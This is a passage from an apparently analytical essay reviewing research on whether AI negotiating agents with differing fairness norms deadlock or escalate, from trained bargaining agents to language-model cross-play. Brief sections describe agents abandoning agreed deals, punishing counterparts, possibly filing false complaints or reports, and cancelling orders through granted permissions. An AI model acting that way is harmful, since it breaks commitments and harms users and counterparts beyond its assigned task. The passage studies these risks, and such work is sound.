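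Anthropic got a contrasting result in an office marketplace where Claude agents sold employees' belongings. Some employees had asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness, but aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, or on its price after accounting for the seller's asking price. The models were more capable than GPT-4o-mini, and their instructions did not tell them to forget everything else. The participants were also colleagues trading small items in a market that Anthropic had not tried to make competitive.

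The competition comes close to testing whether mismatched instructions cause failures, but its main analysis relates each agent's warmth only to that agent's own results. A cold agent that fails with everyone lowers the agreement rate for all its pairings, including those with other cold agents. Support for the third premise would require cold and warm agents to fail together more often than their separate records predict.

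Because every agent negotiated with every other, one could predict each pair's chance of a deal from how often each agent reached deals overall, then check whether pairs with very different instructions did worse than predicted. No agent met a copy of itself, so the baseline would have to be pairs of similar agents instead of identical ones. Vaccaro and colleagues have promised to release the transcripts and instructions, which would let other researchers run this test.

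### Pairing different models

Agents that run on different models may differ in skill as well as norms. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes large differences in how well AI agents negotiate. A less skilled agent may accept a bad price rather than fail to agree.

In the English version of the price-haggling game, GPT-4o as a seller captured 19 to 20 of the 20 units between the two sides' limits, while GPT-3.5 Turbo captured less than 1. Yet 97% of the English games ended in a sale. Sinha and colleagues never paired a model with its own copy, so we cannot tell whether the same models would have failed to agree more or less than 3% of the time when playing against themselves. Their ultimatum results have the same gap. The 7% refusal rate between different models might be an effect of the mismatch, or the models might refuse their own copies just as often.

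Anthropic ran its marketplace four times with the same people and goods, which allows a comparison between markets with one model and markets with two. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only the first run, which used Opus alone, led to real exchanges. It produced 186 of the 782 deals made across all four runs. The other three runs, two of them mixed, averaged about 199 deals, so mixing the models did not cause any obvious collapse in trade.

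People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. An item was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus seller, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. The gap in skill was clearer in prices. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 from Opus buyers. Participants barely noticed the gap and rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

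No failure rate is available for individual negotiations in the marketplace. Its agents listed more than 500 items in the real run and sold fewer than 200, but some unsold items may have attracted no interest, and an agent that disliked one offer could wait for another buyer. Both models also came from the same developer, so they may have had similar fairness norms.

Agents can also fail to agree because of how they were trained. In the tournament in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), one agent had trained only on isolated two-party negotiations, and it found far fewer matches when rival agents competed with it for the same scarce demand. A version trained among rivals avoided that problem but had another, because it received different information in the tournament than in training. An observer who saw only the failed deals might blame either result on clashing norms.

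Some models also fail because they cannot reliably follow the rules. Qian and colleagues excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, both newer than the models they used, because these two could not reliably propose valid trades. If the experiment had included them, their invalid proposals could have looked like stubbornness.

### The results compared

The table shows what each study can and cannot attribute to a difference between the two sides.

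| Study | Models | Did the sides differ in model or language? | Failure rate | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, ultimatum game | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Model only | 7% (English) to 16% (Gujarati), counting refusals | Lower or more varied offers in some languages; effect of mixing models unknown |
| Sinha and colleagues, haggling over a price | Same four | Model only | 0 to 3% | Too few failures to tell |
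| Sinha and colleagues, swapping resources | Same four | Model only | 8 to 10% | Unknown |
| Eom and Khandwekar, main experiment | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Neither | 47.5% (English), 22.7% (Korean) | Buyers treated targets as limits; English sellers conceded less |
| Eom and Khandwekar, repeat | Qwen3.7 Flash | Neither | 65.3% (English), 51.4% (Korean) | Unclear; English sellers again conceded less |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Neither, but instructions differed | 25 to 37% | Instructions, especially cold ones |
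| Qian and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Bayesian agents | Neither | Not measured | Bayesian agents' demands led to many refused offers |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Model, in two of four runs | Not measured | Unknown |

The highest failure rates come from agents that shared a model and a language, and the lowest from agents that ran on different models. The tasks differed too much for this to show that similar agents agree less often. But frequent failure between AI agents is poor evidence of a clash of norms, because agents that differ only in their roles can fail to agree two thirds of the time.

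### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured each agent's standard of fairness and then compared pairs with matching standards to pairs with conflicting ones. An experiment that did so would first ask each agent, on its own, what it would offer, what it would refuse, and how it would divide money that two partners earned with unequal work. Every agent would answer the same questions in the same form. Repeating the questions in different words would show which agents have a stable standard.

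Suppose this yields agent A, which consistently favours equal shares, and agent B, which consistently pays by output. The researcher would then run four pairings: A with A, B with B, and A with B in both arrangements of the roles. If *F* is the failure rate of a pairing, with the agent in the first role written first, the extra failure due to mixing is

½ × (*F*(A, B) + *F*(B, A)) − ½ × (*F*(A, A) + *F*(B, B)).

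Measuring how mixing two models affects agreement requires knowing how often each model agrees with copies of itself. In English, Gemini agreed with its copies 52.5% of the time and Qwen with its copies 34.7%. If the two models agreed with each other 44% of the time, someone who knew only Gemini's rate would conclude that mixing had lowered agreement by 8.5 percentage points. But the average of the two same-model rates is 43.6%, so mixing would not have lowered agreement.

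A and B should at first be the same model with different instructions about fairness, so that they have the same skill. The researcher would then repeat the games with two different models, both when they follow the same standard and when they follow different ones. If failures to agree rise only when the standards differ, norms are the likely cause. If they rise whenever the models differ, skill, style or misunderstanding is a more likely cause.

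The choice of task can help show whether conflicting norms cause the failures. If the agents bargain for Ana, who wove six of the ten baskets, and Ben, who wove four, a clash of norms should cause deadlock when B represents Ana and A represents Ben, but not when they swap clients. When the partners have woven five baskets each, both principles give each 50, so mismatched agents should agree as often as matched ones. If they still agree less often, something other than their fairness principles is the cause.

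The remaining conditions should be the same for every pair, including the language, the number of turns, the urgency of the deal and what the agents know about each other. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for AI agents, tests whether agents favour their own model family by telling them, in one condition, which family they are trading with. If agents knew whom they faced, such favouritism could look like a clash of norms.

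Each agent's prompt should also state its user's true limit separately from any target, and the two users' limits should always leave room for a deal. Every failure between agents that understand the rules would then be a deadlock. Researchers should count invalid moves separately, so that they don't mistake garbled offers for principled refusals.

The experiment need not be very large. If matched pairs fail 30% of the time and mismatched pairs 40%, about 350 independent negotiations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeated negotiations over the same bicycle are not independent, so the researcher would want many different items and contracts, more than the 12 that Eom and Khandwekar used. Small models would keep costs low. The token counts and prices in Vaccaro and colleagues' study imply that one negotiation cost between a tenth and a fifth of a cent, though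 a leading model would cost much more.

To also test the fifth premise, the researcher could run each pairing with a single offer, with 16 turns and with repeated meetings. Some agents could be told that their user only wants the best price. Agents that hold to a norm even when it leaves them worse off should keep failing to agree under all these conditions. If the extra failures disappear once the agents have time to haggle, or once the user's wishes are clear, the agents can adapt, and their different standards need not lead to lasting deadlock.

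## Agents trained on different fairness principles

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues directly tested whether a difference in fairness principles makes bargains fail. They trained small neural networks to play simple games for points, gave some of them different principles, and compared pairs that shared a principle with pairs that didn't. The networks were far simpler than the language-model agents that now haggle over goods. They learned by trial and error, had no access to human writing and could not talk.

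### Four games

Two of the four games, the prisoner's dilemma repeated over many rounds and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid and pick up red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Each agent is therefore tempted to take the other's coins, but both do best if each collects only its own colour.

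The other two games are bargaining problems. One is the B or S game described earlier, with agreements worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), played over many rounds. The other is an asymmetric version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at a time, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin. The agents can take the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together. The Disagreement coin is red or blue, and only the agent of that colour can take it. The agents' total payoff is largest if both always go for the Cooperation coin, but one agent gains more from this than the other. Under a principle that accounts for inequality, the disadvantaged agent can instead take its Disagreement coin from time to time without retaliation.

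### Two ways of training

The first training method is a version of tit-for-tat that Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich developed in 2017. The researcher picks a fairness principle and trains two policies to maximise it together. Another policy learns to punish by minimising the other agent's reward. During play, the agent compares what its counterpart earns with what the counterpart would have earned by cooperating. If the counterpart has gained by deviating, the agent punishes it for a while and then cooperates again.

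Stastny and colleagues used two principles with this method, the utilitarian rule and one they call inequity-averse. The inequity-averse rule takes the total reward and subtracts *β* times the gap between the two agents' recent rewards. For the payoffs of a single round, (4, 1) scores 5 − 3*β* and (2, 2) scores 4, so (2, 2) scores higher whenever *β* is above one third.

The second method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), uses no stated principle. An ordinary learner changes its policy in whatever direction raises its own reward, as if the other agent's policy were fixed. A LOLA learner also takes into account that its own change will alter what the other agent learns next. If *θ₁* stands for the first agent's policy and *V₁* and *V₂* for the two agents' expected rewards, each update adds

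*δ*∇₁*V₁* + *δη*(∇₂*V₁*)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V₂*

to *θ₁*. The first term is the ordinary one. In the second, ∇₂*V₁* measures how much the first agent gains from changes in the second agent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂*V₂* measures how far the first agent can steer those changes. The constants *δ* and *η* set the size of the steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA learners reliably end up cooperating. In the B or S game, they settle on (4, 1) in some training runs and (2, 2) in others, so the researchers sorted them afterwards by the principle their agreement happened to fit.

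### Partners and strangers

In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with. In cross-play, it plays with an agent from a separate training run, as it would if two companies had trained their agents independently. Stastny and colleagues divided cross-play into pairs trained on the same fairness principle and pairs trained on different ones.

They needed a measure of success that did not favour either principle. For each principle *w*, they calculated

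(*w*(outcome) − *w*(failure)) / (largest possible *w* − *w*(failure))

and took the higher of the two results as the normalised score. Suppose that *β* is 1 in the B or S game. Agents that always reach (4, 1) score 1, because no outcome is better by the utilitarian rule, and agents that always reach (2, 2) also score 1, because no outcome is better by the inequity-averse rule. Agents that reach (4, 1) half the time and mismatch otherwise average (2, 0.5). That is half of the utilitarian maximum and a quarter of the inequity-averse one, so they score 0.5.

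In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents usually cooperated with strangers too. In the two bargaining problems, the score fell mildly when strangers shared a principle and sharply when they did not. The table gives the tit-for-tat agents' cross-play scores in the lopsided Coin Game, with agents that hold both principles in the last row and column.

| First agent | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequity-averse | Second agent holds both |
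|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Holds both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian first agent and an inequity-averse second agent scored only 0.12, but they scored 0.92 when they exchanged principles. As with Ana and Ben's baskets, their claims may have conflicted at first because each agent held the principle that favoured it. After the exchange, the disadvantaged agent presumably asked for no more than the other would allow.

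With the Machiguenga and the Hadza, the good pairing almost made up for the bad one, but here the two mixed pairings average 0.52, compared with about 0.89 for the two matched pairings. All of these pairs are strangers, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the gap. This is good support for the argument's third premise, at least for agents that cannot depart from the principle they were given.

The experiment also made clashes somewhat clearer than they would be in practice, because the researchers discarded runs in which training for the utilitarian rule in the B or S game produced the equal outcome instead. A company that trains an agent to follow a principle may not get an agent that follows it. In the lopsided Coin Game, nearly all LOLA learners ended close to the egalitarian outcome, so the "utilitarian" ones differed only slightly from the rest, and mixed pairs did little worse than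 matched ones.

### Mistaking a principle for cheating

The tit-for-tat agents failed in a different way in each bargaining problem. In the lopsided Coin Game, an inequity-averse agent's principle allows it to take a Disagreement coin, but a utilitarian counterpart may detect only that the agent earned points it would not have earned by cooperating. Stastny and colleagues found that their agents classified some of these moves as defection and punished them.

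In the B or S game, nobody gains from a mismatch, so the agents detected no defection and did not punish. They had no other way to respond, so they repeated the mismatch round after round, as happened with the two fixed norms described earlier. An agent therefore needs both to recognise that its counterpart holds a different principle and to have a way to respond.

### Holding more than one principle

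Stastny and colleagues then built a norm-adaptive version of the tit-for-tat agent, which works as follows.

1. The agent receives a set of acceptable principles and starts with one of them, chosen at random or by preference.
2. If the counterpart's behaviour departs from that principle, the agent first checks whether the counterpart is merely following a different one.
3. If so, the agent does not punish. It draws a principle from its set again and plays by that.
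4. If the counterpart is defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

The random draw matters when both agents are flexible. Two agents that always switched to the other principle after a mismatch would never match, because both would switch at once. If each draws at random from the same two principles, they have a 50% chance of matching in each round and lose one round on average before they do.

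Agents take longer to find a shared principle when their lists are longer. If each agent draws at random from ten principles and they share only one, the chance that they match is 1 in 100 in each round, so they lose 99 rounds on average. Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents should more often draw the principles their counterparts are likely to hold.

In the B or S game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no principle in common. In the lopsided Coin Game, having just one agent hold both principles prevented most of the loss in score. The pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the second agent held both and 0.91 when the first did.

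This solution works only for disagreements that the designers anticipated, because they have to list the principles in advance. It also requires the agents to know each other's rewards, which real negotiators have reasons to misstate. And it doesn't resolve disputes over facts, such as how many baskets Ana and Ben each wove.

### What flexibility costs

A flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up following the inflexible agent's principle. The normalised score does not capture this, because an agreement that is best by either principle gets the maximum score, but the agents' users will notice the difference.

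Suppose two companies are about to release agents for the B or S game. The first company profits more from (4, 1) and the second from (2, 2). Each can release a flexible agent or one that insists on the company's preferred agreement. If both agents are flexible, they reach each agreement half the time. The average payoffs below leave out the few rounds the agents lose while searching.

| | Second agent flexible | Second agent insists on (2, 2) |
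|---|---|---|
| First agent flexible | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| First agent insists on (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

Each company does better with an inflexible agent if the other company's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is inflexible. Game theorists call this a game of Chicken. If neither company knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each releases an inflexible agent with probability one third. Both agents are then inflexible one time in nine, and those pairs never agree. Making norm-adaptive agents available would therefore greatly reduce deadlock but not eliminate it.

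Stastny and colleagues also show that a better algorithm cannot remove this loss entirely. If the second agent's policy is part of a stable agreement on (2, 2), the first agent can earn at most 2 against it, even by insisting on (4, 1). Otherwise the first agent would have had a reason to deviate, and the agreement would not have been stable. By the same reasoning, the second agent can earn at most 1 against a first agent whose policy is part of a stable agreement on (4, 1). Two agents that each insist on the agreement they prefer can therefore get at most (2, 1), even if they can talk. An agent that does better against many different principles must concede something that a counterpart can exploit. The paper states the same limit for agents that hold the principle favouring the other side, but this argument does not establish it in that case.

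Many pairs will do much worse than the limit. Stable agreements often depend on each agent punishing any deviation forever, by choosing the action that minimizes the other's best possible reward. In the B or S game, each agent was already choosing that action, so both earn nothing from then on.

### Refusing some of the time

An agent could also accept unfair proposals, but rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. The idea comes from *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013). In its example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 if both cooperate in every round and 8 if both betray in every round. One program offers to cooperate only if it may betray the other once, which would give it 14 and the other 9.

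Accepting is better than getting 8 points, but a program that accepts will get the same offer from everyone who can predict its behaviour. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than it would under the fair deal. For example, a program that considers 12 points each fair could agree to 10 for itself and 11 for the other side. The other side then gets one point less than it would have under the 12-12 split because it insisted on its own idea of fairness.

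In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each party the share that the other considers fair for it. In the B or S game, the second agent considers 2 fair for the first, and the first considers 1 fair for the second, so the result would be (2, 1). This is exactly the limit in Stastny and colleagues' argument. The agents could reach it by rolling a die and playing B together on two faces, playing S together on two others, and making no deal on the last two.

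Another commenter objected that such a rule gives the parties no incentive to be reasonable. A party's claim affects only what the other gets, so it could claim nearly everything out of spite without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version avoids this because the other side loses something with each step away from the fair deal. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalized the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

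Yudkowsky turned the penalty into a probability in *planecrash*, a later work of fiction. Suppose a responder considers 60 out of 100 its fair share, which leaves 40 for the proposer. The proposer believes in equal shares and offers 50. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects 50*p*. This is less than 40 whenever *p* is below 0.8, so the responder accepts just under 80% of the time. The proposer would then do slightly better by offering 60.

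In general, a responder who considers a share of *f* fair accepts an offer of *s* with probability just under (100 − *f*) / (100 − *s*). The table shows the limits for a responder who considers 60 fair.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Responder's average | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 67% | 27 | 40 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 40 |

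When the offer is 50, a responder who always refuses gets nothing, one who refuses by degrees averages just under 40, and one who always accepts gets 50. Accepting is therefore best in a single game against a proposer who will never change. Graded refusal has an advantage when proposers adjust to the responder, because they offer 60 to a responder who refuses by degrees and 1 to a responder who accepts anything. If a fraction *r* of proposers adjust and the rest offer 50, graded refusal earns about 60*r* + 40(1 − *r*) and certain acceptance earns *r* + 50(1 − *r*), so graded refusal earns more once *r* exceeds about 14%. It always earns more than certain refusal unless every proposer adjusts.

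Students as a group already behave somewhat like this. An offer of 20 earns the proposer less than an even split if responders refuse it more than 37.5% of the time, and students refuse it about half the time. But this is mostly because students have different minimums, not because each student chooses at random.

An AI agent can work out the right probability only if it knows what the other side stands to gain, which a buyer's agent usually doesn't know. Yudkowsky points out that it also has to know the other side's alternatives. If the proposer in the example could get 30 elsewhere after a refusal, the responder would have to accept an offer of 50 less than half the time to make it unprofitable, and if the proposer could get 40, the responder would have to refuse every time.

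The method also leaves some deadlock, since the responder in the example still rejects one in five offers from a sincere proposer. A user who wants the bicycle may be unhappy if the agent randomly rejects an acceptable price. The user's benefit comes from the agent's reputation in other negotiations, and proposers have to know how the agent behaves before they will adjust to it.

### Fallbacks that do not reward threats

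The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules are vulnerable to threats because they measure each party's gain relative to what it would get without a deal (the disagreement point). A party can therefore improve its share by making disagreement worse for the other. Suppose two agents divide 100 units and both get nothing without a deal. All three rules give each agent 50. If the first agent can also make the second lose 20 units when there is no deal, the total gain from a deal rises to 120. Each agent then gains 60, so the first ends up with 60 units and the second with 40. Two agents that agree on a principle can still disagree about whether such a threat should count.

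*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, examines this problem in the CoCo value, a rule for dividing gains when the parties can pay each other. Each party names what it will do if talks fail, and the two then maximise their total and split the surplus equally. If one party acquires an option that costs it nothing but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first party can demand $500 for not using it. Parties can therefore gain by inventing ways to hurt each other, even if they never use them.

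Diffractor proposes instead to count only fallbacks that each party would choose if talks failed and it had nothing left to win by threatening. The fallback should be an equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can for itself given what the other does. This excludes any threat that costs even $1 to carry out, because nobody would pay the dollar once bargaining was over.

The post presents this as a partial solution. A game can have many such equilibria, so the parties may instead disagree about which one to use as the fallback. With more than two parties, it is also unclear what each coalition could get on its own. One commenter objects that an agent can choose its whole policy in advance, including a policy of going straight in Chicken, so the threat is more credible than the rule assumes. The commenter adds that agents might change their own preferences before bargaining to get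 a better fallback. Using the actual outcome of failed talks as the fallback would settle the matter, but agents that usually agree will seldom observe that outcome.

### Language models from different companies

Unlike Stastny and colleagues' agents, language models can explain their goals. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in self-play and cross-play. Two agents drew on a shared supply of resources, such as wood and stone, for private projects that needed different mixtures. They exchanged up to five messages each and then placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing that round. Each game lasted four rounds.

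The researchers varied how far the two agents' goals conflicted. In the hardest games, the best joint plan was worth only half the total the agents could have earned if each had the supply to itself. The table shows how much of the best joint plan's value the agents obtained in those games. The last column averages the two models' results when each played with a copy of itself.

| Pair | Mixed pair | Average with own copies |
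|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 60.3% |

All three mixed pairs did better than this baseline, and the same was true at the two lower levels of conflict. In the hardest games, their advantage came mainly from over-ordering less often, and two of the three found the exact best plan less often than the baseline. Still, these results suggest that training by different companies isn't enough to make agents clash. There is a less favourable hint in an older study, *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), where Claude 2 excelled at reaching agreement with its own copies but ranked lower on agreement when it faced other models.

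Yao and colleagues did not give their models different principles, and the models seem to have shared a default. All three sometimes ordered equal amounts of a resource, from 10.7% of rounds for GPT-5 mini to 15.9% for Claude. In about half of those rounds, an unequal division would have been better for the pair, so an equal split can prevent a dispute but still lose much of the possible gain.

In games where the best plan favours one side, taking turns at getting the higher payoff would have been fairer, but the agents rarely did so. The higher payoff went to a different agent than in the previous round only 16.3% of the time, and it alternated through all four rounds in only 2.2% of cases.

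In the hardest games, agents that could communicate obtained 63% of the best plan's value, compared with 18% for pairs of copies that could not. But agents also broke their own agreements. Some proposed a division, heard the other accept it, and then worked out a new order as if the conversation had not happened. An AI judge found abandoned agreements in 41.7% of the rounds where the agents ordered too much. A tit-for-tat agent would treat such a lapse as defection, even if neither greed nor a different fairness principle caused it.

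Revealing both agents' projects from the start raised GPT-5 mini and Qwen's combined value from 79.6% to 85.3% and cut wasteful equal splits from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds. But the agents became twice as likely to repeat a mediocre plan without renegotiating it. Knowing what the other side wants evidently helps, but it does not ensure that agents will look for a better agreement.

### Arguing about principles

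Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate together about which principle to use. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this would need more than a list of preferences. A list like this would show that one party ranks equal shares above payment by output, but not why. Without the reasons, disagreements of principle look like differences in taste, and the parties have nothing to argue about. For instance, Ana could point out that Ben had the better loom, but only if their agents know that she values output because she thinks it reflects effort.

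In experiments with language models, such arguments changed some agents' positions, but unevenly. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents argue for three rounds about how to divide beds, drugs and nursing hours among eight hospital patients. The models were Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both now old. One agent read documents on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off first. The other had either no framework or instructions to favour some demographic groups over patients in greater need.

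The agents did not converge. When a Rawlsian agent faced a biased one, its final plan met 59% of the worst-served patient's needs on average, while the biased agent's plan met 6%. Against an agent without a framework, the Rawlsian agent's plan met 67%. Chaki and colleagues interpret the drop from 67% to 59% as a compromise by the Rawlsian agent. This fits the pattern of the more flexible side conceding, though the biased agent hardly compromised in return. The agents also had little reason to settle, because there was no penalty for failing to agree.

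The same study shows how hard it is to give a language model a principle. Agents with documents on giving priority to the disadvantaged scored higher at maximising expected survival than agents with utilitarian documents (5.54 against 5.17), although the utilitarian agents should have done best.

Models from different companies also differ in how readily they yield. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini debate moral dilemmas in pairs. In one pairing, Gemini changed its first verdict in 41.2% of debates, while its opponent did so in 0.6%. No money was at stake, but if the same models bargained this way, Gemini's user would tend to get the worse deal. Qian and colleagues found that language models accept most offers, so giving way too easily may be a more common problem for them than deadlock.

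One remedy is to choose the principle before anyone knows whom it will favour. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts an earlier experiment for AI agents. In the original, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students compare four principles for distributing income, including the highest average, the highest minimum, and the highest average with a guaranteed floor. A random draw then assigned each student to one of five income classes. The lawsuit experiment described earlier suggests this order may help, since pairs settled more often when they learned their roles after reading the case. Agents that already represent a buyer and a seller would have to set aside their knowledge of those roles.

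### Negotiation between cultural models

*A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the original question about cultures. The researchers trained eight versions of a language model on answers to the World Values Survey, one each for Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. The training data matched the proportions of the survey's answers, so a view held by 30% of a country's respondents made up about 30% of the examples. The researchers then had seven pairs of models seek common positions on 457 contentious topics.

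The researchers compared three procedures. In consultancy, each model gave its view and then revised it after considering the other culture's requirements. In debate, the two models argued over several rounds until both endorsed the other's position or time ran out. The third, a structured negotiation, began with a few core guidelines from each side. In each round, a program calculated how much weight each side should put on its guidelines, and each model then proposed new ones. A proposal scored well if it stayed close to the model's original position, came close to the other side's position, and did not repeat earlier proposals. The negotiation ended when neither side could improve its score.

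Consultancy left the models near their starting points. Debate moved them further, but much of the movement was in one direction. When the American and Thai models debated, their common positions drifted towards the American starting point. The researchers attribute this to a Western bias in the underlying model, which re-emerged as the conversation went on. If the same happens in bargaining, training an agent on a minority culture's norms may not be enough to make it keep them. Such drift would reduce deadlock, but some users' agents would stop representing their norms.

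The structured negotiation ended about midway between the two starting points. It scored 83.9% on the paper's measure of acceptance, compared with 38.9% and 41.0% for the other two procedures. The difference was larger for the United States and China, at 77% against 19% and 23%. The measure is based on how predictable each model's answers are to the other, before and after the negotiation. The paper's formula divides the final gap in predictability by the initial one, so a higher score would mean that more of the gap remained. The reported percentages are therefore presumably reductions in the gap.

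The acceptance result is less impressive than it looks, because the winning procedure rewarded models for moving towards each other's wording and the test measured something similar. The models kept slightly more of their original values under this procedure (56% against 50%), so they did not simply adopt each other's positions. But they were writing joint statements, which can give weight to both sovereignty and human rights in a way that a price cannot.

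## When a failed bargain leads to escalation

A refusal ends the ultimatum game, so high refusal rates aren't evidence of how people would behave if they could go on hurting each other. The argument's sixth premise, that a failed bargain gives a party both a reason and the means to do harm, needs separate evidence.

### What escalation requires

A clash of fairness norms alone can block a deal. It can escalate only if the parties stay in contact and at least one has a way to harm the other and a reason to use it. Escalation is more likely when neither party can turn to another partner or to an authority that would step in.

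AI agents that haggle over bicycles rarely meet these conditions, because their contact usually ends with the negotiation. When Eom and Khandwekar's buyers walked away over a target price, nothing further happened, and an agent in Anthropic's office market could wait for another buyer. Business contracts are different because a supplier's agent and a retailer's agent may have to renegotiate the same terms every month.

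The harm an agent can do depends on the permissions its user grants, not on its idea of fairness. An agent that can only send offers can do little more than waste a counterpart's time. One that controls its user's email, payments and reviews could cancel orders, dispute charges or post false complaints.

The agent also needs a reason to escalate. People often punish out of anger. A model may not feel anger, but it could still copy revenge from human text. An agent can also punish because of a misunderstanding, as when agents studied by Stastny and colleagues punished a counterpart that was only following a different principle. Or it might escalate to carry out a threat it made in advance. A company could publish its agent's rules and prove that the agent always follows them, which would make the agent's threats more believable than a person's.

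In commerce, outside parties usually limit the damage. A marketplace can ban a seller, and a bank can reverse a payment. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies a system that can remove agents when other agents report them for breaking rules. A removed agent earns nothing from then on. The simplest version removes every reported agent, so in a competitive market an agent could eliminate a rival with a false report. The paper also explores versions that are harder to abuse.

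More powerful agents could meet all the conditions. Suppose governments used AI systems to manage disputes over territory or shipping routes. The systems would deal with the same few counterparts for years and might control weapons or essential supplies. No court could reliably restrain them, and a country cannot choose different neighbours.

### Punishing cooperators in sixteen cities

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) tested how 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities used a chance to harm each other. The students played a public goods game in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. Each player earned 20 tokens if everyone kept theirs and 32 if everyone contributed everything,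 but a single player always earned more by contributing less.

In one version, players saw what the others had contributed and could then fine them. Each token spent on a fine took three from the target, and nobody learned who had fined them.

Players in every city fined those who contributed less than they did. Some also fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Spending on these fines was highest in Muscat and Athens and lowest in Boston and Melbourne. The cities differed much less in how players punished low contributors. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities.

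| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Fines raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Players contributed less in cities where they spent more on antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Each token spent on a fine costs the two players four tokens in total, while each token contributed adds only 0.6 to the group's earnings. The group recovers that loss only if the fine leads to nearly seven extra tokens of contributions.

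Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players who received larger fines in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. This pattern was highly significant in seven cities, weakly significant in two and not significant in the other seven. Since the fines were anonymous, players who wanted revenge had to guess whom to blame, and high contributors were the most likely suspects. But some players may have resented people who made them look selfish, or wanted to come out ahead of everyone else. *Explaining Antisocial Punishment* likewise mentions spite and "hyper-competitiveness".

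Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people who trust the police and the courts disapprove of revenge. This fits the idea that an outside authority discourages escalation, although a comparison of 16 cities cannot establish the cause.

### When the target can hit back

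In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let players see who had fined them and fine that person in return. Players retaliated against about a quarter of the fines. Cooperators then became less willing to fine low contributors, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not fine anyone.

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) found in *Punishment, Counterpunishment and Sanction Enforcement in a Social Dilemma Experiment* that groups whose members had five chances to fine each other in every period contributed and earned less than groups with only one or two chances.

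These games measure how readily people hurt others when doing so costs them little, and how retaliation affects cooperation. They show that people who can harm each other and keep interacting will sometimes start a feud, although most of the fines in Nikiforakis's experiment drew no retaliation. They don't measure what people do after a failed bargain, because nobody makes an offer or can leave for another partner. The results from the sixteen cities also don't show that a clash of norms causes revenge, because each group's members came from the same city. To test that, researchers would have to mix players from cities such as Boston and Muscat and compare the mixed groups with unmixed groups from each city.

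### Retaliation between language models

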